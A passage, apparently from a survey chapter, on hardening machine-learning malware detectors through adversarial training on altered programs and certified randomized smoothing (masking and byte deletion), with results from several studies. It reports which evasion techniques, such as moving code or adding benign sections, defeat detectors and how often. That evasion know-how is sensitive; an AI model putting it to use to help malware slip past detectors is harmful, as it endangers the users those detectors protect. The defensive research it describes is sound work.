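That impressive result comes from an easy test. The attacker did not know the model, and DeepTrust was not an official entrant in the problem-space track. Neither track included an adaptive attacker who knows how the sequence of networks works and designs the attack around it. The gap between 19.9% and 77.7% therefore reflects differences in what the attackers knew as well as in whether they attacked with vectors or apps.

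Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested adversarial training on a single network. It raised the share of malware caught from 15.3% to 31.4% with 25 changed entries, and from 5.2% to 10.0% with 100. But the false positive rate also rose, from 0.38% to 1.06%, so part of the gain may have come from the detector flagging more apps in general.

*REPLICANT* (2026) tries to make such comparisons fairer. It tests attacks using Android malware from the year after the detector's training data ends, because a real attacker would face a detector already in use. It also counts only malware that every detector in the comparison catches before the attack, so that the detectors are tested on the same samples.

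The competition entry also shows that training against too powerful an attacker can make a network worse at detecting unaltered malware. When the training attack could change 75 or 100 features and training reused each batch of apps ten times, some networks caught less than half of the unaltered malware, compared with 75.4% for a network without adversarial training. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues think such large changes probably produced unrealistic vectors that kept the networks from learning properly. Randomly choosing which features to change, instead of always choosing the most influential ones, made the heavy training useful again.

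## Adversarial training on working program variants

Training on altered feature vectors protects a detector only if the vectors change the same features as a real attack. Training on altered programs avoids this problem because every example is a file that an attacker could use. But a defender needs a very large number of these programs, and until 2023 the computing power required had limited adversarial training for malware to computed features. Lucas and colleagues were the first to apply it to detectors that read raw bytes, and their study is still the most detailed test of the approach.

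They kept the min-max formula from image recognition but replaced the norm ball with a set of working programs. If P(x) is the set of variants of a file *x* that behave exactly as *x* does, training minimizes the following sum over all training files:

λ · max over x′ in P(x) of L(θ, x′, y) + (1 − λ) · L(θ, x, y)

As before, L is the loss of a model with parameters θ. The correct label *y* is the same for every variant in P(x), because they all behave like the original. The first term is the loss on the worst variant, the second is the loss on the unaltered file, and λ sets their relative weight. If λ is 0.5 and a malicious file has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 2.3 in its worst variant, the file adds 1.2 to the sum, nearly all of it from the variant. Lucas and colleagues trained on batches of eight files, four unaltered and four attacked.

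### Three kinds of change

The study used three published attacks, each of which changes a Windows program in a different way:

- **In-place rewriting** replaces instructions with others that have the same effect. The file keeps its size, and many bytes cannot change at all.
- **Moved code** shifts blocks of instructions to another part of the file and leaves instructions with no effect in their old place.
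- **Appended bytes** adds data at the end of the file that the program never runs.

For moved code and appended bytes, Lucas and colleagues limited the growth of the file to 1%, 3% or 5%. The radius of a norm ball keeps the label correct, but this limit is not needed for that, because the program would still work if the file grew by much more.

Simpler defences exist for two of the three attacks. Hiding all non-executable bytes from the model greatly weakens attacks that append bytes. Converting every program to one standard form undoes in-place rewriting, but the defender has to know all the transformations in advance and disassemble each file before classifying it. Neither defence works against attacks that move code, and hiding random executable bytes reduced the detector's accuracy on unaltered malware too much.

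### The cost of the inner search

An attack on an image takes a few gradient steps and some clipping, while an attack on a program has to analyse the code, find changes that preserve its behaviour and choose among them, one function at a time. The original version of in-place rewriting took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One epoch, a single run through the training data, had 55,000 batches with four attacked files each. Lucas and colleagues calculated that these 220,000 attacks would take about 31 years at the original speed.

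They reduced the time in three ways. The original attacks could make up to 200 passes through a program, but in training they stopped after 1, 3, 5 or 10. This lost little, because most attacks that moved code succeeded on the first pass, and about a third of the successful in-place attacks needed no more than five. Better code reduced the average time for five passes from 2,116 seconds to 132 for in-place rewriting, and from 233 seconds to 63 for moved code. More than 140 workers on 13 servers also ran attacks in parallel, always against the latest version of the model. At 132 seconds each, 220,000 attacks would take one worker 336 days, but 140 workers can finish them in about two and a half. In practice, an epoch took between one and ten days.

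Parallel workers shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computation. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, estimated that the 2023 model trained on all three attacks had used about 15 million seconds of processor time, or 174 days. Testing one detector against the full set of attacks took about 17 days of computation on average.

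The number of original programs also matters, because a model that sees many variants of a few programs could memorize the parts that never change. Partly for this reason, Lucas and colleagues prepared 126,009 programs, while the earlier study that introduced two of these attacks had altered only 200.

### Results when training and attack match

All models started from the same trained MalConv network, which caught 96.1% of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Lucas and colleagues attacked each model with 100 malicious files from the test set. The attacker knew everything about the model and was allowed up to 200 passes, many more than in training. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold at which that model flagged 0.1% of benign files.

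The table shows attack success rates after a full epoch, averaged over the three limits on file growth. The rows for in-place rewriting and moved code are also averaged over models trained with 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes.

| Trained on | In-place rewriting | Moved code | Appended bytes | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| In-place rewriting | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95% |
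| Moved code | 15% | 14% | 65% | 95% |
| Appended bytes | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% |

The best individual models did better than these averages. When the training attack matched the test attack, attack success fell from 90% to 5% for moved code, from 26% to 6% for in-place rewriting and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. The 5% may be slightly too low, since the paper elsewhere gives 9% for models trained on ten passes of moved code, and the follow-up lists 5%, 8% and 11% for the most robust of these models at the three growth limits.

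Adversarial training therefore works on programs when the formula contains the right set of changes. It does not need a norm ball, continuous inputs or a projection that is fast to compute, but doing without them takes a great deal of computation. The search does not have to find the true maximum either, since a model trained on attacks of at most ten passes held up well against attacks of 200.

Training against one kind of change gave only partial protection against others. Training on moved code also helped against appended bytes, probably because both attacks insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the model. Training on in-place rewriting, which inserts no such blocks, did almost nothing against appended bytes. The model trained on all three attacks had no comparable weakness. It was more robust to appended bytes than the model trained only on appended bytes, perhaps because training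 on moved code also helped.

This broad protection came with a drop in the share of unaltered malware that the model caught, from 96.1% to 91.2%. Of the 13,906 malicious files in the test set, the original network missed about 545 and the hardened one about 1,220. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of the malware a detector scans has been altered to evade it, which the study did not try to estimate.

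The figures come from only 100 files. Each attack ran five times, which averages out the attack's randomness but doesn't reduce the error from testing so few files. A measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 22%, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are convincing, and Lucas and colleagues saw the same trends when they trained a second network, AvastNet, on in-place rewriting and moved code.

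### Random changes and weaker attacks

Image classifiers often become more robust when they train on randomly cropped, rotated or brightened pictures. The equivalent for malware classifiers is to train on programs with random behaviour-preserving changes, rather than changes chosen to mislead the model. This helped little. Training on randomly moved code lowered the success rate of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on chosen moves for the same number of passes lowered it to 13%. Training on random appended bytes lowered the success rate of the byte-appending attack from 84% to 79%, compared with 30% for chosen bytes. Training on random in-place rewriting had no effect.

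Random variants did not save much time either. For moved code and appended bytes, choosing the changes took at most 20% longer than making them at random. For in-place rewriting, choosing them was nearly four times as fast.

So the attack used in training has to mislead the model but doesn't have to be strong. The table shows models trained on moved code with different numbers of passes.

| Passes in training | Average time per file | Success of moved code |
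|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

A single pass gave most of the protection. Robustness also came early in training. After 10,000 of the 55,000 batches, the average success rate of attacks that moved code had already fallen to 21%. The remaining batches lowered it only to 14% and mainly helped on unaltered files, where the share of malware caught rose from 89.8% to 94.8%.

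Training on small changes also protected against larger ones. A model trained only on files that had grown by 1% resisted attacks that grew files by up to 5% nearly as well as a model trained on all three growth limits.

Stronger training attacks can make a model worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on appended bytes at all three limits, the share of unaltered malware caught at 0.1% false positives fell from 96% to 17%, and the success rate of appended-byte attacks rose from 84% to 94%. The two effects are connected because a model that can no longer separate benign from malicious files needs a very high threshold to keep false positives rare, and altered malware can then easily score below it. Training only on 1% growth avoided the drop in detection.

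### Training on files that do not run

Most of the computing time goes into keeping the programs working, so Lucas and colleagues also tried a method that ignores this requirement. It finds the bytes that most influence the model's classification, up to 1% of the file, and replaces them with misleading values. This usually breaks the file, so an attacker couldn't use it, but a static detector can still train on it.

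In 2023 this gave partial protection. Attack success rates fell from 90% to 67% for moving code, from 84% to 54% for appending bytes, and from 26% to 22% for in-place rewriting. Detection of unaltered malware also fell, from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on any of the three real attacks caused at 1% file growth. Lucas and colleagues suspected that the broken files differed too much from ordinary ones.

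The 2024 follow-up reversed this result. Lucas and colleagues changed the method in several ways:

- They grouped the altered bytes into one to five continuous blocks, which resemble what moved code and appended bytes leave in a file.
- They used dropout, which sets random parts of the input and of the network's later layers to zero during training, so that the model cannot rely on a few bytes.
- They altered one file per batch instead of half of them.
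- They tried altering fewer bytes and training for up to three epochs.

The next table compares the best resulting model with the earlier model trained on all three working attacks. For moved code and appended bytes, it gives success rates at 5% growth, the hardest case, so the figures are higher than the averages above.

| Trained on | In-place rewriting | Moved code | Appended bytes | Unaltered malware caught | Processor time |
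|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Working variants, all three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 15.0 million seconds |
| Broken files with altered blocks | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 0.93 million seconds |

The broken files gave better protection with about a sixteenth of the computation and no measurable loss on unaltered malware. Training took roughly 11 days on a single server.

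Part of the lead may come from selection. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models with different settings, attacked them all with the same 100 files and reported the most robust one, whose result is probably partly luck. The 2023 study compared only 39 models. Lucas and colleagues also changed several things at once, and one of them, dropout, might have helped the older method too.

Even so, this is strong evidence that a training example does not have to run. As with feature vectors, the changes made in training need to be similar to those made in the attack, and the altered blocks resemble the real attacks closely enough to stand in for them. But the researchers knew which attacks they were imitating and tested against those same attacks.

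Testing then became the slowest step, since attacking all 375 models took several months. The follow-up shows that a simple statistical model can predict a detector's robustness from measurements that take about five seconds per file, such as the success of appended bytes. The predictions correlated with measured robustness at 0.9 or above in two of three trials, and attacking only the tenth of the models predicted to be most robust almost always found the best one. This saves time in choosing a detector, but its robustness still has to be measured with real attacks.

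### Changes that training left out

Lucas and colleagues also attacked the 2023 model with changes that were not used in its training, such as renamed sections, added sections and an invalid checksum in the file header. The model trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original network, so its protection partly carried over to the new changes.

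Even this may be too easy a test of unseen changes, because some of them add content to the file, much as appending bytes does. But five of the seven changes sometimes broke the program, so some of the files that evaded detection may no longer have worked.

The study has other, similar limits. All three attacks require unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that a standard tool can disassemble. A packed program is compressed or encrypted, so its real code appears only when it runs. About 27% of the files in the test set were packed. MalConv caught 93% of the packed malware before any attack, but the experiments do not show how well hardened models resist altered packed files. The 100 attacked files were all smaller than 512 kilobytes, and the attacks were not combined.

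The maximum in the formula covers only the variants in P(x), and in practice these come only from transformations that the defender has implemented. A model can reach a very low loss on all of them and still fail on a file altered in another way. Adversarial training on images is similarly limited to the chosen norm, but researchers can describe the whole norm ball, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways to rewrite a program. Gimenez and colleagues instead restrict the form of the detector so that whole classes of change cannot help the attacker.

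### Hardening Android detectors with a learned attack

*REPLICANT* provides the clearest measurement of this weakness. It hardens seven Android detectors that use DREBIN's features and compares two sources of training examples. Both add code from benign apps to malware and leave the original code in place. The older one, which Pierazzi and colleagues designed, runs a new search for each app and always picks the addition that looks best. The newer one is a learned policy, a model that is trained on many apps and chooses additions partly at random during training.

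After 15 rounds of hardening, the researchers attacked every detector with both methods, giving the attacker full access to the model. The table shows average attack success rates and the F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month of testing. Before hardening, that F1 score was 80.4%.

| Hardened with | Success of the learned attack | Success of the older attack | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |
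| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |

Training on the learned attack made the detector more resistant than training on the older attack did, even when the older attack was used against it. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the learned attack's variants. The older method mostly reuses a small group of additions, so the detector learns to resist those and little else, while the learned policy's random choices cover many more combinations. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had explained the success of randomized rounding in the same way.

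Some failures don't show in the averages. After hardening with the learned attack, one of the seven detectors still missed the older attack 51.2% of the time. Another, Sec-SVM, gained protection, but its F1 score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the detectors with only half of the available code additions. When the attacker had the same half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors hardened with that attack. The researchers then gave the attacker the other half in steps of 10%, and the success rate rose to 91.3%. For detectors hardened with the older method, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

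This result is more worrying than the 49% that Lucas and colleagues measured for unfamiliar changes, because here the attacker only inserted new pieces of benign code in the same way as before. Protection that had looked nearly complete depended on which pieces the defender had happened to use.

Detectors also need regular updates, because malware and benign apps change over time, and ordinary updates can undo the hardening. *REPLICANT* tested this over three years with learned attacks that stayed fixed. Their average success against hardened detectors was 0.1% without updates and 19.4% with monthly updates on 400 newly labelled apps. When the updates also included attacked apps, success was 0.6%, and accuracy on new apps was almost the same as with ordinary updates. A defender who chooses adversarial training therefore has to keep producing attacked programs for as long as the detector is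 in use. The 0.6% is probably optimistic, because real attackers would adapt during those three years.

### An uneven supply of training examples

Rullo raises a different objection, which is that an attack may not produce enough useful variants to train on. Let V(m) be the set of all working variants of a malicious file *m*, and let D be the detector. The variants that evade detection are

E(m, D) = { m′ in V(m) : D(m′) = benign }

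The detector may correctly flag every working variant of *m*, in which case this set is empty and no attack can succeed. If the set is not empty, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that a search will find a member. A failed search therefore does not show whether the file has no evading variant or the attack missed it.

An empty set of evading variants is good for a defender because the detector already resists every working variant of that file. The min-max formula does not need evading variants either. It uses the variant with the highest loss, which always exists, even if the detector still flags it. Lucas and colleagues trained on the variant the attack had produced when it stopped, whether or not it fooled the model. Rullo's objection applies to methods that keep only evading variants, and to any method that cannot tell a file with no evading variants from one where the search failed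 to find them.

In his experiments, successful attacks were spread unevenly across malware families and techniques. He took five files from each of 57 malware families and applied 11 published attack techniques to each file, with MalConv as the target. The techniques produced 4,336 evading variants, but the number per family ranged from 2 to 155, and more than half came from a single technique. Nine of the 11 techniques found no evading variant for most of the files, although only 1.7% of the files had no evading variant from any technique. Generating the variants for one family took about 655 minutes, not including the time to check that the altered programs still worked.

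Training on more variants did not always work better. In one family, MalConv caught only one of ten new samples before adversarial training. Training on five variants from one technique raised that to ten, while training on 49 variants from another raised it only to four. Rullo found that the less useful variants lay close together in the model's internal representation, so most of them added nothing new. Ten samples per family is a small test, but the explanation agrees with the results from *REPLICANT*.

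Training on the variants also raised the false positive rate, which had been below 1% throughout. For three families it rose above 10%, far too high for a deployed detector. Rullo's alternative, which trains on synthetic internal vectors instead of programs, had false positive rates between 1% and 8%.

### Wrong labels on altered malware

Defenders could use ready-made collections instead of generating variants themselves. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published nearly 78,000 altered Windows malware files in two sets, one labelled by family and the other by type. They added some of these files to the training data of decision-tree classifiers that use EMBER's features, and tested the classifiers on other files from the same collection.

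When the training data contained no altered files, 26.1% of the altered malware in the family set and 72.9% in the type set evaded detection. Adding correctly labelled variants to the training data generally lowered both rates. The same tools had produced the training and test files, so the improvement again shows protection against known attacks.

The benefit of adversarial training depends on correct labels. A defender who collects altered malware in the wild may label it with another classifier, and a variant that fools this classifier enters the training data as benign. Košťál and Jureček simulated such errors. In the family set, training still helped when a tenth of the added variants were mislabeled, but when a fifth were, more malware evaded detection than before adversarial training. In the type set, mislabeling a fifth did not cause this increase.

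In the worst case, every added variant had the wrong label. These mislabeled files made up 0.5% of the training data for the family set, yet the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on unaltered files stayed at 0.9960, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

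## Smoothing by masking or deleting bytes

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against changes like those it was trained on. Randomized smoothing can also protect against unforeseen changes if they are small enough. But the standard version adds Gaussian noise, which would turn a program's bytes into unrelated ones. For discrete data such as bytes, researchers have instead replaced, masked or deleted random entries.

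### Replacing random entries

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) develops smoothing for inputs whose entries come from a fixed set of values. The method keeps each entry with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. The base classifier labels many of these randomized copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The certificate covers every change up to a certain Hamming distance, so it holds even if an attacker changes a few entries to any values in the set.

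As with Gaussian noise, the proof requires finding the worst possible base classifier. To find it, Lee and colleagues rank all possible random copies by how much more likely each is to come from the original input than from the altered one. The worst classifier correctly labels only the copies at the top of this ranking, which the altered input rarely produces.

On ImageNet, this method certified 53.8% of images against a change to any one colour value and 17.6% against changes to any seven, compared with 37.2% and 13.8% for Gaussian noise. But the certificates can be much too cautious. On black-and-white MNIST digits, Lee and colleagues certified 77.4% of images against any two changed pixels. When they tried every possible change of that size, 92.6% of the images kept their correct label.

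### Masking random entries

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) replaces pixels with a special value that marks them as missing. The base classifier can then distinguish hidden pixels from genuine ones, which it cannot do when pixels are replaced with random values. Each copy of a picture with *d* pixels shows only *k* of them, chosen at random.

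This makes the proof short. Suppose an attacker changes *r* pixels. If a copy shows none of them, it looks the same whether it comes from the original or the altered picture, so it gets the same label. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The attacker can therefore take away at most a share Δ of the votes, and a label that starts with more than 1/2 + Δ is safe.

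An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each copy shows 45 of them and the attacker changes 8, Δ is about 38%, so the correct label needs about 88% of the votes. Using 45 pixels per copy, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the test images against any 8 changed pixels, and the smoothed classifier was correct on 96.7% of unaltered images. The median certified radius on MNIST was twice that of random replacement. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels, compared with a single colour value for random replacement.

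*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier malware defence that replaces random bytes with a padding symbol and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. It resisted attacks better than an ordinary detector but needed more computation. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes masking groups of computed features instead of bytes.

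Hiding part of a program can make malware much harder to detect. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that hides a random 25% of a program's executable bytes, and it missed nearly half of the unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Smoothing usually hides far more than 25%, so it needs a base classifier trained on files with most of their content missing.

### Why these certificates leave out insertions

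Random replacement and masking both compare the original and altered inputs position by position, so the two inputs must be the same length. Lee and colleagues state this limit when they extend their method from pictures to other sequences.

Malware attackers often add content, and a single inserted byte shifts everything after it. Nearly every visible position may then show a different byte, so the masking proof fails, and a certificate against 100 overwritten bytes gives no guarantee against one inserted byte.

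### Deleting random bytes

RS-Del, the method that Huang and colleagues developed, removes bytes instead of masking them. It works as follows:

1. Delete each byte of the file independently with probability *p*, and join up what remains.
2. Let the base classifier label the shortened file. Huang and colleagues used MalConv, trained on files shortened in the same way.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 copies and take the majority label.
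4. Classify another 4,000 copies and compute a lower bound on that label's true share of the votes, with 95% confidence. The certified radius follows from this bound. If the bound is too low for the label to win, abstain.

The certificate covers edit distance, so the attacker may insert, delete and substitute bytes in any combination. Smoothing can handle all three kinds of edit by only deleting bytes. Suppose an attacker inserts an X into the word DETECTOR to make DETXECTOR. If the random deletion removes the X, the result is a random copy of DETECTOR. With *p* = 99.5%, this happens in 99.5% of copies, so the vote can hardly change.

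A similar argument works for substitutions and deletions. If the attacker substitutes a byte, copies of the original and altered files still match whenever smoothing deletes the byte in that place. If the attacker deletes a byte, copies of the altered file match the copies of the original that have also lost that byte. Smoothing needs only that similar files produce similar collections of copies. Deleting bytes during smoothing also makes the copies much shorter, which reduces the computation.

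### A proof based on what two files share

The usual proof sorts all copies by their likelihood. That is impractical here because the same shortened file can arise from the original in many ways, and the altered file can be any of a huge number of files of different lengths. Huang and colleagues instead use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence that deletion alone can produce from both the original and the altered file. For DETECTOR and DETEXTOR, it is DETETOR.

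Suppose the original file has *n* bytes and its longest common subsequence with the altered file has *m*. With probability p^(n−m), the random deletion removes every original byte outside that subsequence. The resulting copies can also come from the altered file. If both files have the same length, these copies are equally likely to come from either, so the alteration doesn't change their contribution to the vote.

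The remaining copies make up a share of 1 − p^(n−m). The proof assumes the worst about them, which is that all of them voted for the winning label and that the altered file loses every one of those votes. After *r* substitutions, at most *r* bytes of the original lie outside the common subsequence. If the label started with a share μ of the votes, it therefore keeps at least

μ − 1 + pʳ

Huang and colleagues prove that no mix of *r* edits gives a smaller bound than *r* substitutions. With *p* = 99.5% and μ = 99%, the label keeps at least 59.6% of the votes after 100 substitutions, 60.0% after 100 insertions and 98.3% after 100 deletions. Insertions, which malware attackers use often, therefore weaken the guarantee almost as much as substitutions.

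### The certified radius and its ceiling

The label is safe as long as its remaining share is at least the share it needs to win. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p ⌋

- *r* is the number of byte edits that the certificate covers.
- μ is the share of random copies that receive the winning label. In practice it is the lower bound from step 4.
- ν is the share that the label needs to win, which is 1/2 if the defender treats both labels alike.
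- *p* is the probability of deleting each byte.
- The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

With *p* = 99.5% and ν = 1/2, a vote of 80% certifies a radius of 71 bytes, a vote of 90% certifies 101, and a vote of 99% certifies 134. A unanimous vote gives log(0.5) / log(0.995) = 138.3, so the radius cannot exceed 138 bytes.

The formula for deletion smoothing limits the radius it can certify. Once an attacker has substituted 139 bytes, more than half of the copies contain at least one byte that differs between the original and modified files, and the proof counts all of those copies as lost. Gaussian smoothing has no such limit in theory, because its radius keeps growing as the vote approaches 100%.

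Apart from changing ν, the only way to raise the ceiling is to delete more bytes. The table shows how deleting more affected accuracy on Sleipnir2, a dataset of about 70,000 Windows programs. The second column is based on a 250-kilobyte file, which is roughly typical of the dataset.

| Bytes deleted | Bytes left, on average | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered files |
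|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 25,000 | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 12,500 | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 7,500 | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 2,500 | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 1,250 | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 250 | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

Huang and colleagues consider 99.5% a good compromise. The median radius there is 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file. Nearly all the median radii are at or very near the ceiling, so the votes must have been almost unanimous. Even the one-byte gap at 99.5% can come from sampling alone, because 4,000 unanimous votes prove only that the true share is at least about 99.9%. A better detector would therefore hardly increase the median radius.

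Brute force still could not provide this guarantee. Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ classifications, whereas their procedure takes 5,000.

### What deletion costs in detection

Surprisingly, a detector can work with 0.5% of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signs of malware, such as the frequencies of byte values, survive random deletion, and that others occur in several places. The vote also combines many different samples, so at 99.5% deletion, 1,000 copies together contain about 99% of the file's bytes.

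Sleipnir2 may also be an easy test, because its benign files all came from one Windows 7 virtual machine with more than 300 software packages installed. Results were worse on VTFeed, the larger collection from VirusTotal that Lucas and colleagues also used. Accuracy there fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% at 97% deletion and 86.9% at 99% deletion, with median radii of 22 and 68 bytes respectively. The researchers could not put VTFeed on their computing cluster because of its licence terms, so they tested fewer settings and did not try 99.5% deletion.

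Accuracy also understates the loss, because it averages over benign and malicious files. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of benign files were flagged. On Sleipnir2, the share of malware missed rose from 1.8% without smoothing to 6.8% at 99.5% deletion. An accuracy of 86.9% on VTFeed means the detector missed, or abstained on, about a quarter of the malware. Detection would be lower at the 0.1% false positive rate that production systems aim for. The researchers also chose these thresholds on the test files, which tends to make results look better than they would be in use.

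Smoothing is slow as well. On a desktop computer, producing 1,000 shortened copies of a 1-megabyte file took nine or ten seconds, but classifying them took less than a tenth of a second. Huang and colleagues had not optimized the code that makes the copies.

Huang and colleagues adapted Levine and Feizi's masking method to malware. It certified fewer files than deletion at every radius, even against attacks that only substitute bytes. The network also learned more slowly with masking, and each round of training took about five times as long because masked files keep their full length.

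Deletion can also work on whole machine instructions, which a disassembler identifies. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, but counted in instructions or other chunks of the file. Each chunk can contain several bytes, so the certificate can cover larger changes.

### Moving the guarantee towards malware

A defender has little need to protect benign files from being disguised as malware. Huang and colleagues therefore increase the radius for malicious files by lowering the share of votes a file needs to count as malicious. At a threshold of 5%, an attacker has to bring the malicious votes down from nearly 100% to less than 5%, instead of to just under half. In the formula, this lowers ν from 0.5 to 0.05 for malicious files, which raises the ceiling from 138 to 597 bytes.

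A lower threshold would normally cause more false positives. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues made the base classifier less likely to call a copy malicious, which kept the false positive rate at 0.5%. The table shows the results on Sleipnir2 with 99.5% deletion.

| Votes needed to flag a file | Malware missed | Median radius, malware | Highest possible | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
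| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 138 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 459 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 918 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 1,057 | 0 |

The guarantee for malware roughly quadrupled with almost no effect on detection, but benign files fared worse. The gains stop at 582 bytes because a stricter base classifier gives malware fewer votes. The formula gives the median malicious file about 99.5% of the votes at the 5% threshold, but only about 93% at the 0.5% threshold.

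### Attacks that change more than the certificate covers

Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector with five published methods. They ran one of the methods twice, once with full knowledge of the model and once with access only to its scores. An attack on a file counted as successful if at least one of five attempts worked. The table compares success rates against an ordinary MalConv and the smoothed version, using 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed.

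| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Typical edit distance | Sleipnir2, ordinary | Sleipnir2, smoothed | VTFeed, ordinary | VTFeed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code | Full | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Altered unused bytes | Full | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Altered obsolete header | Scores only | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered header fields | Scores only | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
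| Moved code | Scores only | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Added benign sections | Scores only | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Four of the six attacks changed far more bytes than any of the certificates cover. Smoothing did at least as well as the ordinary detector on both datasets against a different but overlapping set of four. That set includes both header attacks, which almost never worked even against the ordinary detector, and one of them never evaded either detector.

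The best evidence for smoothing is its effect on attacks that move code. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded about 17 to 20 percentage points less often, even though these attacks typically changed more than a hundred times as many bytes as the 137 certified at the best setting. Smoothing can help this far outside the certificate because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier, whereas a real network doesn't change its answer every time it sees an altered byte.

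Results for the two largest changes were inconsistent across datasets. Smoothing made the detector much weaker against altered unused bytes on one dataset and much stronger on the other. For added benign sections, the pattern was reversed. Huang and colleagues suspect that such large changes can drown out the signs of malware. Random deletion does not prevent this, because it leaves the share of altered or added bytes roughly the same. If 2.1 megabytes of benign content are added to a 250-kilobyte program, they still make up about nine in ten of the bytes in a typical copy after deletion.

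Attacks prepared against the ordinary detector and then reused on the smoothed one mostly failed. Those that altered unused bytes, for example, succeeded at most 2.9% of the time. Attacks that added benign sections were again the exception, with success rates of 99.6% and 100%. An attacker can therefore defeat the smoothed detector by adding benign sections, without any access to it.

In all these tests, the smoothed detector deleted 97% of the bytes, so its certificates covered at most 22 bytes. Only the attack on header fields typically made changes that small. The results do not show how a detector that deletes 99.5% of the bytes would perform. To save computation, Huang and colleagues also used only 100 copies for the vote when they attacked the smoothed detector directly.

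Gibert and colleagues conclude that a radius of 128 bytes is too small, since leading attacks usually change thousands. They also question whether random noise suits malware, because attackers tend to add content in a few specific places instead of scattering changes across the file. Their own defence takes a vote over continuous chunks of the file.

Closing the gap by deleting more bytes would be hard. By the formula, a certificate for 17,200 bytes, the typical size of the code-moving attack, would require a detector that recognizes malware from about 10 bytes of a 250-kilobyte file. Lowering the voting threshold to 5% would raise that number to about 43. Certifying 2.1 megabytes would require deleting so much that most copies would be empty at either threshold. A certificate based on edit distance therefore cannot cover attacks that add large blocks.

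### Adapting the deletion rate to length

RS-Del deletes the same share of every file. A long file can usually lose a larger share than a short one and still be recognizable, so a single rate gives long files smaller certificates than they could have. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length, so that longer inputs keep roughly the same number of elements instead of the same proportion. For example, keeping about 20 words means deleting 90% of a 200-word text and 98% of a 1,000-word text. Short texts have a minimum rate, because deleting too little would leave them with no useful certificate.

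This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate. A copy that could come from either the original or the altered text may then be much more likely to come from one than the other, depending on the copy's length. *AdaptDel* groups the copies by length and calculates the worst way the votes could be distributed among the groups.

The experiments covered text, not malware, and used four datasets: Yelp reviews, SpamAssassin emails, IMDB film reviews and LUN, a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with fixed-rate deletion and masking, with the largest gains on long texts. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points.

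The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only a handful of extra edits is needed for that growth, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by at least the size of the vocabulary, which is in the tens of thousands.

Executable files also vary greatly in length, so the idea may suit them. But even if the radius for malware grew by 50% as well, from 137 bytes to about 205, it would still be far below the 17.2 kilobytes that moving code typically changes.

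## Certificates for one inserted block, for features and for network traffic

A certificate based on edit distance covers a small number of changed bytes anywhere in a file, but many attacks add or overwrite thousands of bytes in one place. De-randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against this kind of change. Levine and Feizi developed it for images in which an attacker replaces a single patch.

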